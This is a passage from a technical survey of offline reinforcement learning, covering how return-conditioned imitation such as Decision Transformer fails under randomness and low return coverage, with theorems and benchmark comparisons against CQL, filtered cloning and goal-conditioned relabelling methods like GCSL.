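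The first experiment in Dichotomy of Control is a choice between two actions with random rewards. In one version, the better action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the log, while the worse one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up 90%. Each action therefore has 9 successes per 100 logged attempts on average, so a policy conditioned on success picks each half the time. It succeeds in 50% of cases, compared with 18% for the log and 90% for the best policy. After training on 1,000 attempts, the paper's method came close to the best possible score in every version.

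Yang and colleagues next used FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. They collected only 100 trajectories per setting and varied the chance of slipping and the share of random actions in the log. With 30% random actions, Decision Transformer and Dichotomy of Control performed about equally. With 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every slip probability. With 70%, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still found reasonable policies.

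A third method in these tests used an encoded future with a simpler penalty, similar to the latent plans that Lynch and colleagues learned from play. That penalty limits all information about the future, including both the agent's actions and luck. A penalty strong enough to remove the luck from z therefore also removes too much information about the actions. This method was no better than Decision Transformer on the worst FrozenLake logs. On simulated robots with random disturbances, it and Dichotomy of Control both generally beat Decision Transformer, and Dichotomy of Control had the larger advantage on harder robots such as a humanoid.

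### Randomness in a mobile phone network

Researchers designed these tests to expose or repair the problem. In *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control*, Helson, Alizadeh and Giovanidis (2026) asked the more practical question of which existing method a network operator should use. They simulated five users moving among three base stations. At each step, the policy can raise or lower each station's threshold for accepting a connection. The reward measures how satisfied users are with their data rates.

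The log contains 500 trajectories from an expert policy and 500 from a partly trained one, each 100 steps long. Helson and colleagues compared CQL, Decision Transformer and Critic-Guided Decision Transformer. Critic-Guided Decision Transformer first trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the average return after an action, and then trains the policy to favour actions with high predicted returns. They varied how unpredictably the users move, which makes the next state random, and then added *fading*, random variation in signal strength that affects only the rewards. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches the expert under the same conditions.

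| Condition | Decision Transformer | Critic-Guided | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited movement | 95.1 | 95.6 | 94.6 |
| Free movement | 81.5 | 83.0 | 84.8 |
| Free movement, half the expert data removed | 59.9 | 67.9 | 81.4 |
| Free movement, half the weaker data removed | 81.7 | 83.5 | 82.3 |
| Free movement with severe fading | 47.7 | 80.4 | 94.0 |

Each score is an average over only 30 test trajectories. With free movement, the returns vary so much that the standard error is about 9 points, so the small differences in the second and fourth rows could easily be due to chance. Decision Transformer's collapse under severe fading is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Under two milder kinds of fading, it scored about 84, similar to the critic-guided version, while CQL scored 89 and 93. Return labels seem to work under moderate noise but not when the noise hides the effect of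 the actions.

The third row shows why the composition of the log matters. When users move freely, the partly trained policy sometimes gets a better return than the expert by luck. Suppose it reaches the requested return in 20% of its trajectories and the expert does so in 60%. In an evenly mixed log, a quarter of the trajectories with that return come from the weaker policy. Removing half of the expert data raises that share to 40%, so the imitator copies more of the weaker policy's lucky trajectories. CQL lost only 3.4 points when the expert data was halved.

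Helson and colleagues recommend CQL as the default for highly random networks and consider sequence models competitive when randomness is milder and high-return trajectories are plentiful. CQL received only the current state, and they suggest that Decision Transformer also benefited here from its memory, because users walk in straight lines and past signal strengths help to predict future ones.

They got a similar result with a simulated spacecraft. Adding random wind lowered Decision Transformer's score from 90.4 to 83.5 and CQL's from 101.2 to 96.9, while the critic-guided version stayed at about 92. Helson and colleagues note that in 2023 Bhargava and colleagues tested the effect of randomness by adding noise only after training. That is a different problem, because logs from a deterministic environment contain no lucky trajectories to imitate.

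### Random exits in a maze

Luck can also mislead value learning. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes mazes with teleporters because many goal-reaching methods assume a deterministic environment and are too optimistic in a random one. A teleporter sends the robot to one of three exits at random. One exit is a dead end, which penalises what *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) calls "lucky" optimism.

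Bae, Hwang and colleagues tested seven earlier methods on these mazes in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One was HIQL, a value learner that plans through intermediate goals. HIQL trains its values with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. This pulls a state's value towards the best continuations in the log, whether the robot chose them or got them by chance. A correct Bellman backup would average over the three exits instead.

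With a four-legged robot and a log of long walks, HIQL reached 42% of its goals in the teleporter maze, while the best earlier method reached 53%. When Bae and colleagues varied the number of teleporters from none to four, HIQL's success rate was high without teleporters and fell substantially as they were added. On logs of short walks, HIQL failed without teleporters, but with them it succeeded about a third of the time by relying on a lucky exit.

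Bae and colleagues' own method builds a map whose landmarks are places where the future is hard to predict. Before planning a route through a landmark, it checks everywhere the logged trajectories went next, and it avoids the landmark if any of those places cannot lead to the goal. It can still use a teleporter when the goal requires one. On the long-walk log, the method had a success rate of 90%, compared with 42% for HIQL. Its average success rate over the long-walk and short-walk logs was 91.2%, which fell to 44.3% when the researchers replaced the check with an ordinary estimate of the distance between landmarks.

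## 2022: how much good behaviour the log must contain

Even where luck plays no part, a policy needs examples of the outcome it must deliver. In the delivery robot's building, a return of 9 is possible from the street door, but no logged trip achieved it, so a policy asked for 9 has nothing to imitate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed how much this matters using *return coverage* (α), the probability that the logged behaviour achieves the requested return from a given starting state. From the door, return coverage is 1/3 for a request of 5 and 0 for a request of 9.

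### A limit on the shortfall

Their first theorem is about a perfect imitator with unlimited data. Each episode lasts H steps and each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed H. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. **Return coverage.** From every starting state, the logged behaviour achieves the requested return with probability at least α.
2. **Near-determinism.** Every action in every state has one usual result, meaning a reward and a next state. Anything else happens with probability at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
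3. **A consistent target.** After each step, the target falls by the reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer.

Then

requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

In a fully deterministic environment, ε is 0, so the right-hand side is 0 for any positive α. The policy then achieves any requested return that the logged behaviour can achieve, however rarely. It is optimal if the user requests the best possible return and the log covers it.

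A little randomness changes this. With ε = 0.001, H = 10 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10, which is still a useful guarantee. With α = 0.001 the limit is about 100, ten times the largest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The same happens in long episodes. If H is 100 and α is still 0.1, the limit is 120, which exceeds the largest possible return of 100.

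The 1/α term comes from selecting on a rare result. If one trajectory in a thousand achieves the requested return, and a freak event also happens in one trajectory in a thousand, the freak event could explain every success. The policy would then imitate actions that had nothing to do with the successes.

The proof applies the reweighting formula from Bayes' rule, β(a | s) · P(ω | s, a) / P(ω | s), at every step, with the current target as ω. In a deterministic environment, the action fixes the reward and the next state, and the target falls by that reward. The chance of meeting the target after taking the action therefore equals the chance of meeting the new target from the next state. When we multiply the probabilities over a whole episode, each step's P(ω | s, a) cancels the next step's denominator. The policy therefore assigns each action sequence that achieves the requested return its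 probability under β divided by the return coverage, and assigns zero to all other sequences.

Randomness makes the cancellation slightly inexact at each step, by at most about ε/α + ε. The environment may also do something unusual while the policy is running, which adds another ε per step. There are H steps, and each failure can reduce the return by at most H, so the total loss is at most ε(1/α + 2)H².

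The user also has to know which return to request. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that tuning takes much more work if nobody knows a good target. If rewards are continuous, no two trajectories have exactly the same return, so α is 0 for every request. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore replaces the probability of an exact return with a probability density, and allows rewards to vary slightly around their usual values. It also covers policies that take a second target, a limit on a safety cost. In its experiments, these policies sometimes exceeded the requested cost and sometimes stayed far below it. The extended theorem shows that the gap between requested and achieved values varies smoothly with the request, apart from a small bias and a remainder that vanishes as the log grows. A few cautious trials in the real environment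 can therefore reveal which requests are safe.

### Three problems with a single decision

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use very small examples to show that the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Each example has one decision and rewards that are random with probability ε (say, 1%).

In the simplest example, there is only one action, which gives a return of 1 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 gets 0.01 on average, so it falls short by 0.99 even though it had no better action to choose.

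Now suppose two actions are equally common in the log. One always gives a return of 0.99, and the other gives 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always picks the second action and averages 0.01, much as in the gambling example. Here, conditioning on 0.99 instead fixes the problem completely.

In the last example, no requested return makes the policy reliably choose the good action. The example is a more extreme version of the two-action test that Yang and colleagues used. The good action returns 1 in 99% of cases but makes up only 1% of the log, while the bad action returns 1 in 1% of cases and makes up the other 99%. Each action produces 99 successes in every 10,000 logged attempts, so a policy asked for 1 again chooses between them at random. It averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.99. The only other return in the log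 is 0, and a policy asked for 0 takes the bad action almost every time.

The theorem's limit on the shortfall is close to the actual value here. Return coverage is 1.98%, so the limit is 0.01 × (1/0.0198 + 2), or about 0.53, and the actual shortfall is 0.5. Both actions behave predictably 99% of the time, which most people would call nearly deterministic, but the shortfall is still large because success is about as rare in this log as surprises are.

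### When the log is limited

A real log is finite and a real network makes mistakes. The second theorem compares a trained policy with the perfect imitator:

perfect imitator's return − trained policy's return ≤ (C/α) · H² · √(2L)

L measures how far the network's predictions are from the true action probabilities, averaged over the states and returns in the log. C is the largest factor by which the perfect imitator visits any state more often than the logged behaviour did. Return coverage now has to hold for the policy's current target in every state, not only at the start.

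Dividing by α accounts for the same mismatch that probably made validation loss a poor guide for Emmons and colleagues. If only 1% of the log has the requested return, the network's predictions for that return can be badly wrong with hardly any effect on L.

The guarantee is also weak unless the average error is very small. With C = 2, α = 0.1 and H = 10, an average error of one millionth still allows a loss of 2.8 out of 10. The part of the error that comes from limited data shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

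Return coverage can be tiny even if every individual step is common. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a deterministic example in which an episode begins with a choice between a rich branch and a poor one, and the log contains each choice half the time. The agent can collect 1 per step on the rich branch, or 0.5 per step on the poor one, until it takes another action and stops earning. At each step, the logged behaviour keeps collecting with a probability of 10% on the rich branch and 50% on the poor one.

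Suppose the user requests a return of 3. On the rich branch this takes three collecting steps in a row, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. On the poor branch it takes six, which has probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. The policy therefore mostly chooses the poor branch, as it does for every whole-number request from 1 to H/2. A request for 0 favours the rich branch, but the policy then collects nothing there.

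The poor branch can produce any return up to H/2, but none above it, so the policy chooses the rich branch and collects only when the requested return is above H/2. The logged behaviour achieves such a return with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2), which is one trajectory in 10 billion for a 20-step episode and one in 10²⁰ for a 40-step episode.

Yet about 5% of trajectories collect at least once on the rich branch, so a log of 1,000 trajectories has around 50 that include this step. Dynamic programming needs only those examples, because they show that collecting gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it can collect again. Repeated Bellman backups then compute the value of continuing to collect.

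### What the alternatives require

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare their bounds with an existing bound for a cautious form of dynamic programming and with one they derive for filtered cloning. In the table, N is the number of samples and ρ is the share of trajectories the filter keeps.

| | Return conditioning | Filtered cloning | Dynamic programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | nearly deterministic | nearly deterministic | may be random |
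| What the log must cover | the requested return, from every start | high returns, from every start | the states and actions of the best policy |
| What the user must choose | a return to request | the share to keep | no target |
| What the model must represent | the logged actions for each return | the actions in good trajectories | values, and the results of Bellman backups |
| Error shrinks with | fourth root of N | fourth root of ρN | square root of N in theory, fifth root in a practical version |

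Dynamic programming requires less of the environment and the log than return conditioning does, but its requirement for the model is harder to check. The network must be able to represent, at least approximately, the Bellman backup of every value function it can represent. A larger network can represent more value functions, but it must then represent their backups too. Return conditioning only needs a network that can fit the logged actions, as in any other supervised problem.

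Good coverage does not remove this difficulty. *A Tutorial* (2025) collects results on when offline value learning is possible with an amount of data that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It can be impossible even when the model can represent the values of every policy and the log covers everything that any policy could reach. It becomes possible if the data come from running a policy, or if the model also meets the requirement about Bellman backups. Under the stronger assumption that the environment is linear in known features, it is enough for the log to cover one good policy.

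Filtered cloning has nearly the same requirements as return conditioning, but a filter ranks all trajectories together, regardless of where they started. If we keep the best quarter of the delivery robot's log, only the trip from the lift with a return of 9 remains, leaving the policy no example of what to do at the door. With return labels, the user can request 9 from the lift and 5 from the door.

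Unlike return conditioning, filtering also discards data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect return conditioning to do better when low-return trajectories still contain useful information about how to act. They add that return conditioning must learn a harder function, which may cancel the benefit.

Taken literally, though, their bounds favour filtering when good trajectories are rare. Suppose 1% of trajectories achieve the return we want. Filtering leaves a hundredth of the data, which multiplies the error from limited data by the fourth root of 100, or about 3.2. Conditioning on the return keeps all the data but divides the error by α, here 0.01, which multiplies it by 100. Both figures are worst cases and may be loose. In the worst case for conditioning, the network fits all the mediocre outcomes perfectly and makes its mistakes on the requested one. A filtered policy cannot fail this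 way because it never trains on the mediocre outcomes.

### A point mass, a maze and a pen

To test the effect of return coverage separately from luck, Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving in a plane with a goal region in the centre. The log held 100 trajectories of 400 steps from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. They kept this behaviour the same and changed only the reward:

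- **Dense:** 1 in the goal region, falling gradually with distance from it.
- **Sparse:** 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- **"Ring of fire":** 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.

The ring is larger than the goal region, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring and ends with a negative return. The log therefore contains few, if any, trajectories with a positive return, even though it contains the information needed to reach the goal. Neither the small RvS network nor Decision Transformer learned to earn a positive return with this reward. Both also struggled with the sparse reward, although a positive return there does mean that the trajectory reached the goal. They did well with the dense reward, because a walk that gets closer to the goal has a higher return than one that stays away. IQL, a value learner, did even better.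 TD3+BC, a simpler value learner with a cloning term, was sometimes unstable even with the dense reward, because the log did not cover the whole plane.

On the public D4RL logs, value learners generally beat both return conditioning and cloning. The difference was greatest in AntMaze, where return conditioning could fail completely in the larger mazes. AntMaze is deterministic, so luck cannot explain this. Bhargava and colleagues later found only a small difference between CQL, a value learner, and Decision Transformer, which conditions on return, in the smallest maze. CQL scored 71.3 and Decision Transformer 66.7, while cloning scored 15.4. In a separate maze task with a reward only at the target, CQL scored 19.9 and Decision Transformer 6.7.

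This is consistent with the RvS study, whose strong AntMaze scores came from goal labels rather than returns, although the theorems themselves are not about goals. A failed walk adds to the coverage of every place it passed through, even though it adds nothing to the coverage of a return of 1.

Cloning only the successful walks had worked far better than return conditioning in that study, so low return coverage is not the whole explanation. Return conditioning's weakness is consistent with the second theorem, because the requested return may make up too little of the training data for the network to learn it well.

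Return conditioning did best on Pen, in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen. The log held 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not perfect. TD3+BC was highly unstable on so little data. IQL performed about as well as return conditioning overall but worse than Decision Transformer. With a log of 5,000 expert trajectories, the value learners matched return conditioning. This fits the idea that value learners need data covering a wide range of states, while return conditioning needs good trajectories. But the larger log also came from a different source, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

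The advantage on 25 demonstrations may also be fragile. When Bhargava and colleagues ran the task with human demonstrations, plain cloning scored 85.7, Decision Transformer 78.4 and CQL 72.5. Return labels may be unnecessary when the log is this small and its demonstrations are this competent.

### Failures that help a value learner

Cloning and value learning are the two main alternatives to outcome-conditioned imitation. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, asked which of them to choose, even for a log from an expert. (Kumar also led the 2019 study *Reward-Conditioned Policies*.) Their analysis covers tasks in which no return exceeds 1, such as those where the agent either succeeds or fails. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the distance from the best possible return is at most

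cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + SH/N

cautious value learning: √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N

Here S is the number of states, N is the number of logged steps, and H is the effective length of an episode. C* is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often a pair occurs under the best policy to how often it occurs in the log. It equals 1 if the log comes from the best policy.

For example, with 100 states, an effective length of 100 and a million logged steps, SH/N is 0.01. With perfect data, the limit is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for value learning, so cloning has the better guarantee. If C* rises to 1.01, the limit for value learning barely changes, but the limit for cloning rises to 0.51 because its first term is now 0.5. More data does not reduce that term, because a cloned policy copies the expert's mistakes.

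Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can beat cloning by much on perfect data without further assumptions. They argue that real experts are seldom perfect, and that the starting states often change after data collection. Value learning can also do better if only a few states are *critical*, meaning that few actions are good enough there. Almost any forward movement will do in a wide corridor, for example, while a narrow doorway requires a particular one. Rewards help a value learner identify the many acceptable actions in the corridor, whereas a cloned policy has to reproduce the expert's exact choices everywhere.

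One set of their experiments compared expert data with an equal amount of data from a noisy version of the expert, including failed attempts. The tasks required a simulated robot arm to perform several operations in order, using camera images. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
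| Open, grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

The failures show what happens after a mistake, which the clean demonstrations rarely do. On seven Atari games, CQL trained on noisy data also did better than cloning trained on expert data. CQL clearly beat a method that estimates the behaviour policy's values and then improves on that policy only once.

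The table also shows how much tuning matters. Untuned CQL was worse than cloning on two of the three tasks. Kumar and colleagues tuned it without running the policy, by checking the learned values for signs of overfitting or underfitting and adjusting the network. They gave cloning an unfair advantage by reporting its best version from any point in training. Tuned CQL did not win everywhere. On human demonstrations with a robot hand, it was ahead at hammering (78.1 to 71.0), behind at opening a door (79.1 to 86.3) and about level on the pen task (74.1 to 73.0). In a large AntMaze with expert data, it scored 0, against 4.8 for cloning.

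Kumar and colleagues did not test return conditioning, but Brandfonbrener's theorems suggest that it would benefit much less from the noisy data. Failed attempts provide the wider range of states and actions that Bellman backups need. But in a log of fixed size they also replace successful attempts, which lowers the return coverage of success and can hurt return conditioning.

### Which method for which log

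Bhargava and colleagues compared CQL, Decision Transformer and plain cloning, changing one property of the log or the task at a time. They ranked the locomotion trajectories by return and trained each method on a growing share of the best ones. CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data, while Decision Transformer needed about 20%. On the worst trajectories from the medium-replay logs, Decision Transformer learned about a third faster than CQL.

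They also added an equal amount of random behaviour to each log. Cloning's performance dropped the most, while CQL's and Decision Transformer's each dropped by less than 10% on average. CQL was erratic, though. With human demonstrations, its success rate fell almost to zero at lifting a cube and nearly doubled at moving a can. On a simulated humanoid with 376 state variables, CQL's average score was 55.8, Decision Transformer's was 43.2 and cloning's was 17.0.

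Cloning still did best on unaltered human demonstrations, even with logs from the least skilled operators. It succeeded 59.5% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Decision Transformer and 5.8% for CQL. Those operators' trajectories were more than twice as long as an expert's, and Bhargava and colleagues suggest that CQL had trouble passing a reward at the end back through so many steps.

A control experiment shows when the return label itself is useful. Bhargava and colleagues trained the same transformer with and without the label. Both versions received only the current step as input. The machine logs come from several stages of an agent's training, with a reward only for success. The figures are success rates in per cent.

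| Log | Transformer with label | Transformer without label | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, skilled operator | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.3 |
| Square, skilled operator | 53.3 | 52.0 | 78.7 |
| Lift, machine | 96.0 | 77.9 | 65.3 |
| Can, machine | 92.8 | 48.7 | 64.7 |

The label made almost no difference on the human logs because the returns hardly varied. On the machine logs, which mix successes and failures, it added 18 and 44 percentage points. A useful log for return conditioning therefore needs varied returns as well as good trajectories. On the task in the second row, a plain network did far better than the transformer, so choosing a transformer can lower performance by more than the label raises it.

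Bhargava and colleagues recommend Decision Transformer for sparse rewards and low-quality data, cloning for human demonstrations, and CQL when the environment is very random and the data is poor. A 2026 study by Helson and colleagues supports the advice about randomness. In a simulated mobile network, CQL held up much better than Decision Transformer under severe noise.

The advice about sparse rewards has held up less well. In 2025, Omori and colleagues repeated the machine-log tests and added filtered cloning, which trains a small network to imitate only the successful trajectories. Its average success rate was 89%, against 86% for Decision Transformer, 45% for plain cloning and 30% for CQL. Decision Transformer trained on the same successful trajectories reached 91%. The differences among the top three scores are within the variation between runs, so the return label gave no measurable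 benefit once the failures had been filtered out.

Both of those logs contain many successes, with 244 in 1,500 trajectories for lifting and 716 in 3,900 for moving the can. Return coverage of success is therefore roughly 16% and 18%. In Key-to-Door, where Chen and colleagues had also found filtering and conditioning about equal, coverage was 3%. The theorems give no useful guarantee when successes are very rare, such as one in a thousand trajectories, and none of these tests covers that range.

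## 2022: logs gathered for many different goals

Return coverage assumes that a single behaviour policy produced the log. But when a method such as GCSL gathers its own data, it pursues a different goal in each episode and then trains on all the episodes together. Eysenbach and colleagues show in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that this mixing can make the new policy worse than the one that gathered the data, even with unlimited data and a perfect model.

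### Averaging, then reweighting

Let β(a | s, g) be the probability that the data-gathering policy takes action a in state s while pursuing goal g. Relabelling ignores the original goal, so imitation starts from the average over all of them:

β(a | s) = sum over g of P(g | s) · β(a | s, g)

P(g | s) is the share of visits to s during which the policy was pursuing g. Conditioning on an achieved goal then reweights this average, by the same Bayes formula as for any other label:

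π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · Q(s, a, g) / V(s, g)

Q(s, a, g) is the (discounted) probability of reaching goal g after taking action a in state s and then following the averaged policy. V(s, g) is the mean of Q(s, a, g) over actions drawn from that policy.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the reweighted policy does at least as well as the averaged one, as with conditioning on success. The key step is that, under the new policy, the mean of Q in a given state is

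(mean of Q²) / (mean of Q) ≥ mean of Q

where the means are over the averaged policy's actions. The inequality holds because the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean.

But the averaged policy ignores the goal, so it is easy to beat. The more important comparison is with β(a | s, g), the goal-directed policy that gathered the data. Relative to that policy, averaging may lose more reward than reweighting regains. The paper's example has one state, a single number as the action, and two equally common tasks that reward different actions. Averaging merges the two tasks' policies into one. Reweighting by each task's rewards separates them again, but the resulting policies receive about 13% less reward than the original ones.

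The same thing happens with round numbers. Suppose the delivery robot is in the hall and can turn left for the kitchen or right for the office, but its wheels slip and it ends up in the wrong room 20% of the time. The log has 100 trips with orders for the kitchen and 100 with orders for the office. The robot turned the correct way on 90 trips of each kind, so its success rate was

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

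Altogether, it turned left 100 times and right 100 times. The averaged policy therefore turns each way half the time and succeeds 50% of the time. Of the 100 trips that ended in the office, 80 had turned right and 20 had turned left. A policy that imitates them turns right 80% of the time and succeeds in

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of cases. This is much better than 50% but worse than the 74% the robot started with. The 20 trips that turned left and slipped into the office count as demonstrations of how to get there, and most of them were trips to the kitchen.

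### When repetition makes things worse

Ghosh and colleagues had considered repeated data collection crucial to GCSL. In the example above, a second round would change nothing, because the two goals are equally common and the average remains half left and half right. The outcome is worse if 90% of the orders are for the kitchen. In 1,000 trips, the robot then turns left 820 times and right 180 times. Slips bring 164 of the left turns to the office, while 144 of the right turns arrive there as intended. Fewer than half of the trips that ended in the office had turned right, so the new policy usually turns the wrong way when it has an order for the office. Repeating the calculation gives:

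| Round | Turns right for the office | Reaches the office | Reaches the kitchen | Success over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 1 | 47% | 48% | 77% | 74% |
| 2 | 29% | 38% | 78% | 74% |
| 3 | 18% | 31% | 79% | 74% |

Eventually the robot turns left for every order and reaches the office only when it slips. The overall success rate barely changes, so anyone who tracked only that rate would miss the problem.

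Eysenbach and colleagues found the same pattern in two small experiments. In one, three tasks share three actions. The first can be solved only with action 1, while on the third, action 1 succeeds 30% of the time and action 3 succeeds 40% of the time. Repeated imitation found the best policy for the first task, but its final policies for the other two were worse than the initial ones. In the other experiment, an agent moves around a grid towards one of two goals, and pursues one goal nine times as often as the other. The agent learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one.

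Averaging has no effect if the tasks involve different states, because each state's average then includes only one task. It can help if the tasks need similar actions, since each task gets more examples. It does harm when tasks share states but need different actions there. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this to happen more often with varied starting states, a wide range of tasks and random environments. If the robot never slipped, it would have turned right on every trip that ended in the office, and averaging would do no harm.

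A user who cares about only one goal can avoid the averaging by pursuing that goal in every episode. With exact updates, repeated imitation then converges to the best policy for that goal. The user can also label some outcomes as failures and leave them out of training. In a one-dimensional grid where the tasks were to go far left or far right, Eysenbach and colleagues counted only the outermost positions as successes. This lowered performance when data was scarce and raised it when data was plentiful, compared with labelling every position as a success for one side or the other.

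### Undoing the average

For users who need several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose a normalised version of the method. It trains the usual policy π(a | s, g) on relabelled data and a second policy, π_N(a | s), on the same actions without any goal. The second policy is an estimate of the average, so dividing by it leaves only the effect of the action on the goal. The new policy applies this ratio to the previous goal-directed policy:

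new policy ∝ β(a | s, g) · π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

To choose an action, the program samples several candidates from the previous policy, computes the ratio for each, and picks one with probability proportional to its ratio.

In the robot example with mostly kitchen orders, the ratio for the office is 0.47 / 0.18 for turning right and 0.53 / 0.82 for turning left, so right gets four times the weight of left. The robot previously turned right on 90% of its office trips. After the update it turns right on 97% of them, since (0.9 × 4) / (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.97. It then reaches the office on 78% of all office trips, compared with 48% after ordinary relabelling.

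In longer tasks, a second error remains. The ratio measures how useful an action is if the averaged policy continues afterwards, whereas the robot will actually continue towards a particular goal. To limit this error, the full method uses a relabelled example only if the policy would have taken the same actions with nearly the same probability when pursuing the new goal. If the two probabilities differ by a factor outside the range 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the program discards the example. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, with exact updates and finitely many states, actions and tasks, the policy's expected return eventually comes within

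2γε / (1 − γ)²

of the best possible, where γ is the discount factor.

With γ = 0.99, the expression in this guarantee equals 19,800ε. Returns in the proof cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is meaningless unless ε is below about 0.00005. It also doesn't cover the main experiments, because the researchers didn't filter any examples in them. In a separate test on the four-room navigation task, filtering did not lower performance, even though it discards data.

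On the original GCSL tasks, the normalised method's median improvement over GCSL was only 3%. Eysenbach and colleagues then changed the tasks in two ways to make averaging more harmful. First, they collected a fixed log from a trained GCSL policy, but took its preferred action only 5% of the time and a random other action 95% of the time. The median improvement on this log was 149%. Second, they returned to repeated collection but narrowed the range of goals, for example by using only half of the possible door angles, and the median improvement was 62%. They suggest that the usual benchmarks may be accidentally easy because their actions and goals are close to uniform. A log of real deliveries, with many orders for a few popular rooms, would probably look more like the biased versions.

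### Why more rounds cannot fix the noise

That year, Štrupl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about upside-down reinforcement learning with episodic resets, where every attempt starts afresh. They assume unlimited data and perfect imitation, and omit the original algorithm's preference for high-return episodes. The new policy for a goal g with h steps left is again an average policy multiplied by an average Q. The averages cover different deadlines as well as different goals, because each command includes a number of steps.

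They prove that the policies cannot converge to the optimum if three conditions hold in some state with one step left:

- Two goals have no best action in common.
- Every action has some chance of reaching the first goal.
- Every action has some chance of reaching the second goal.

The slipping robot shows why. To turn right on 99% of its office trips, it must favour right by 99 to 1. Reweighting favours right by only 4 to 1, so the average policy would already have to favour right by about 25 to 1. The same average policy can't also favour left by about 25 to 1, as it would have to for the robot to turn left on 99% of its kitchen trips.

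The paper's example has two actions, each of which reaches its intended destination 60% of the time and the other destination 40% of the time. The best policy always chooses the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. The next policy, trained on its relabelled data, chooses the matching action only 60% of the time, so the success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% and stays there in every later round. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories per round, Štrupl and colleagues confirmed that a policy that started at the optimum got worse and did not recover.

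### How close to deterministic is close enough?

Many practical environments have only a little noise, and *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* estimates how much these methods can tolerate. It measures noise by a number δ, which is twice the largest probability, over all states and actions, that an action has an unusual result. After many rounds, the probability of choosing a non-optimal action is at most about

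(Nδ/2) / ((1 − b) · c)

Here N is the maximum number of steps, and b, which grows with N and δ, is an upper limit on the error in the action values. The quantity c is 2/(N(N + 1)) times the probability of the rarest relevant starting combination of state, goal and deadline. This version of the result requires every relevant combination to occur at the start of some episodes.

The limit is informative for a single decision. If the robot slips 1% of the time and both orders are equally common, then δ = 0.02, b = 0.02 and c = 0.5, so the robot turns the wrong way at most about 2% of the time, compared with a true figure of 1%. If episodes instead last up to ten steps and begin with one of 1,000 equally likely combinations, c is about 0.000018, and the limit is below 100% only if unusual results occur fewer than about twice in a million steps. In the paper's example of a three-by-three grid,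 the limit also worsens quickly once δ exceeds about 0.00001, or one unusual result in 200,000 steps.

These figures mostly reflect the proof's crude estimate of how often the policy visits each state, as its authors acknowledge. The method can work with much more noise than the proof allows. The paper also gives limits for environments with only one best action in each relevant state, and for policies that mix some uniformly random actions into every update. The second result needs neither special assumption. Near some non-deterministic environments, however, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can cause a large jump in the success rate.

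The paper also simulates movement among three positions with different amounts of noise. Repeated rounds raised the success rate when noise was low and lowered it when noise was high. At δ = 0.25, performance rose sharply at first and then slowly declined, and the best results generally came within the first three rounds. Users therefore also have to choose the number of rounds, probably by testing the policy after each one.

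The proof of convergence is much simpler if training uses only trajectories that reached the goal they were pursuing by the deadline. Each goal then has its own data, so there is no averaging, and the procedure becomes reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm that converges to an optimal policy even in random environments. Of the robot's 100 trips with orders for the office, 74 succeeded, and 72 of those turned right. A policy that imitates the successful trips therefore turns right 97% of the time, the same as with the normalised method. But this approach discards every failed attempt, including those that hindsight relabelling was meant to make usable.

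### Learning from the goal that was missed

Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, use each trajectory twice. If a robot sets out for B and arrives at C, its actions serve as good examples for C and, usually, as bad examples for B. Their method, GCSL-NF (the letters stand for "negative feedback"), trains a network to estimate the probability that an action leads to a given goal. Two errors contribute to the training:

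- For relabelled goals, the network should predict 1 for the logged action. A smaller penalty pushes its predictions for all actions towards 0, so that it cannot simply predict success everywhere.
- For the original goal, the network should predict how similar the final state is to that goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted probability. A second network learns the similarity from the trajectories. It treats two states as close if they occur within a few steps of each other in the same trajectory, and as distant otherwise. This helps when the raw observations are misleading. For example, two points on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates but may be many steps apart.

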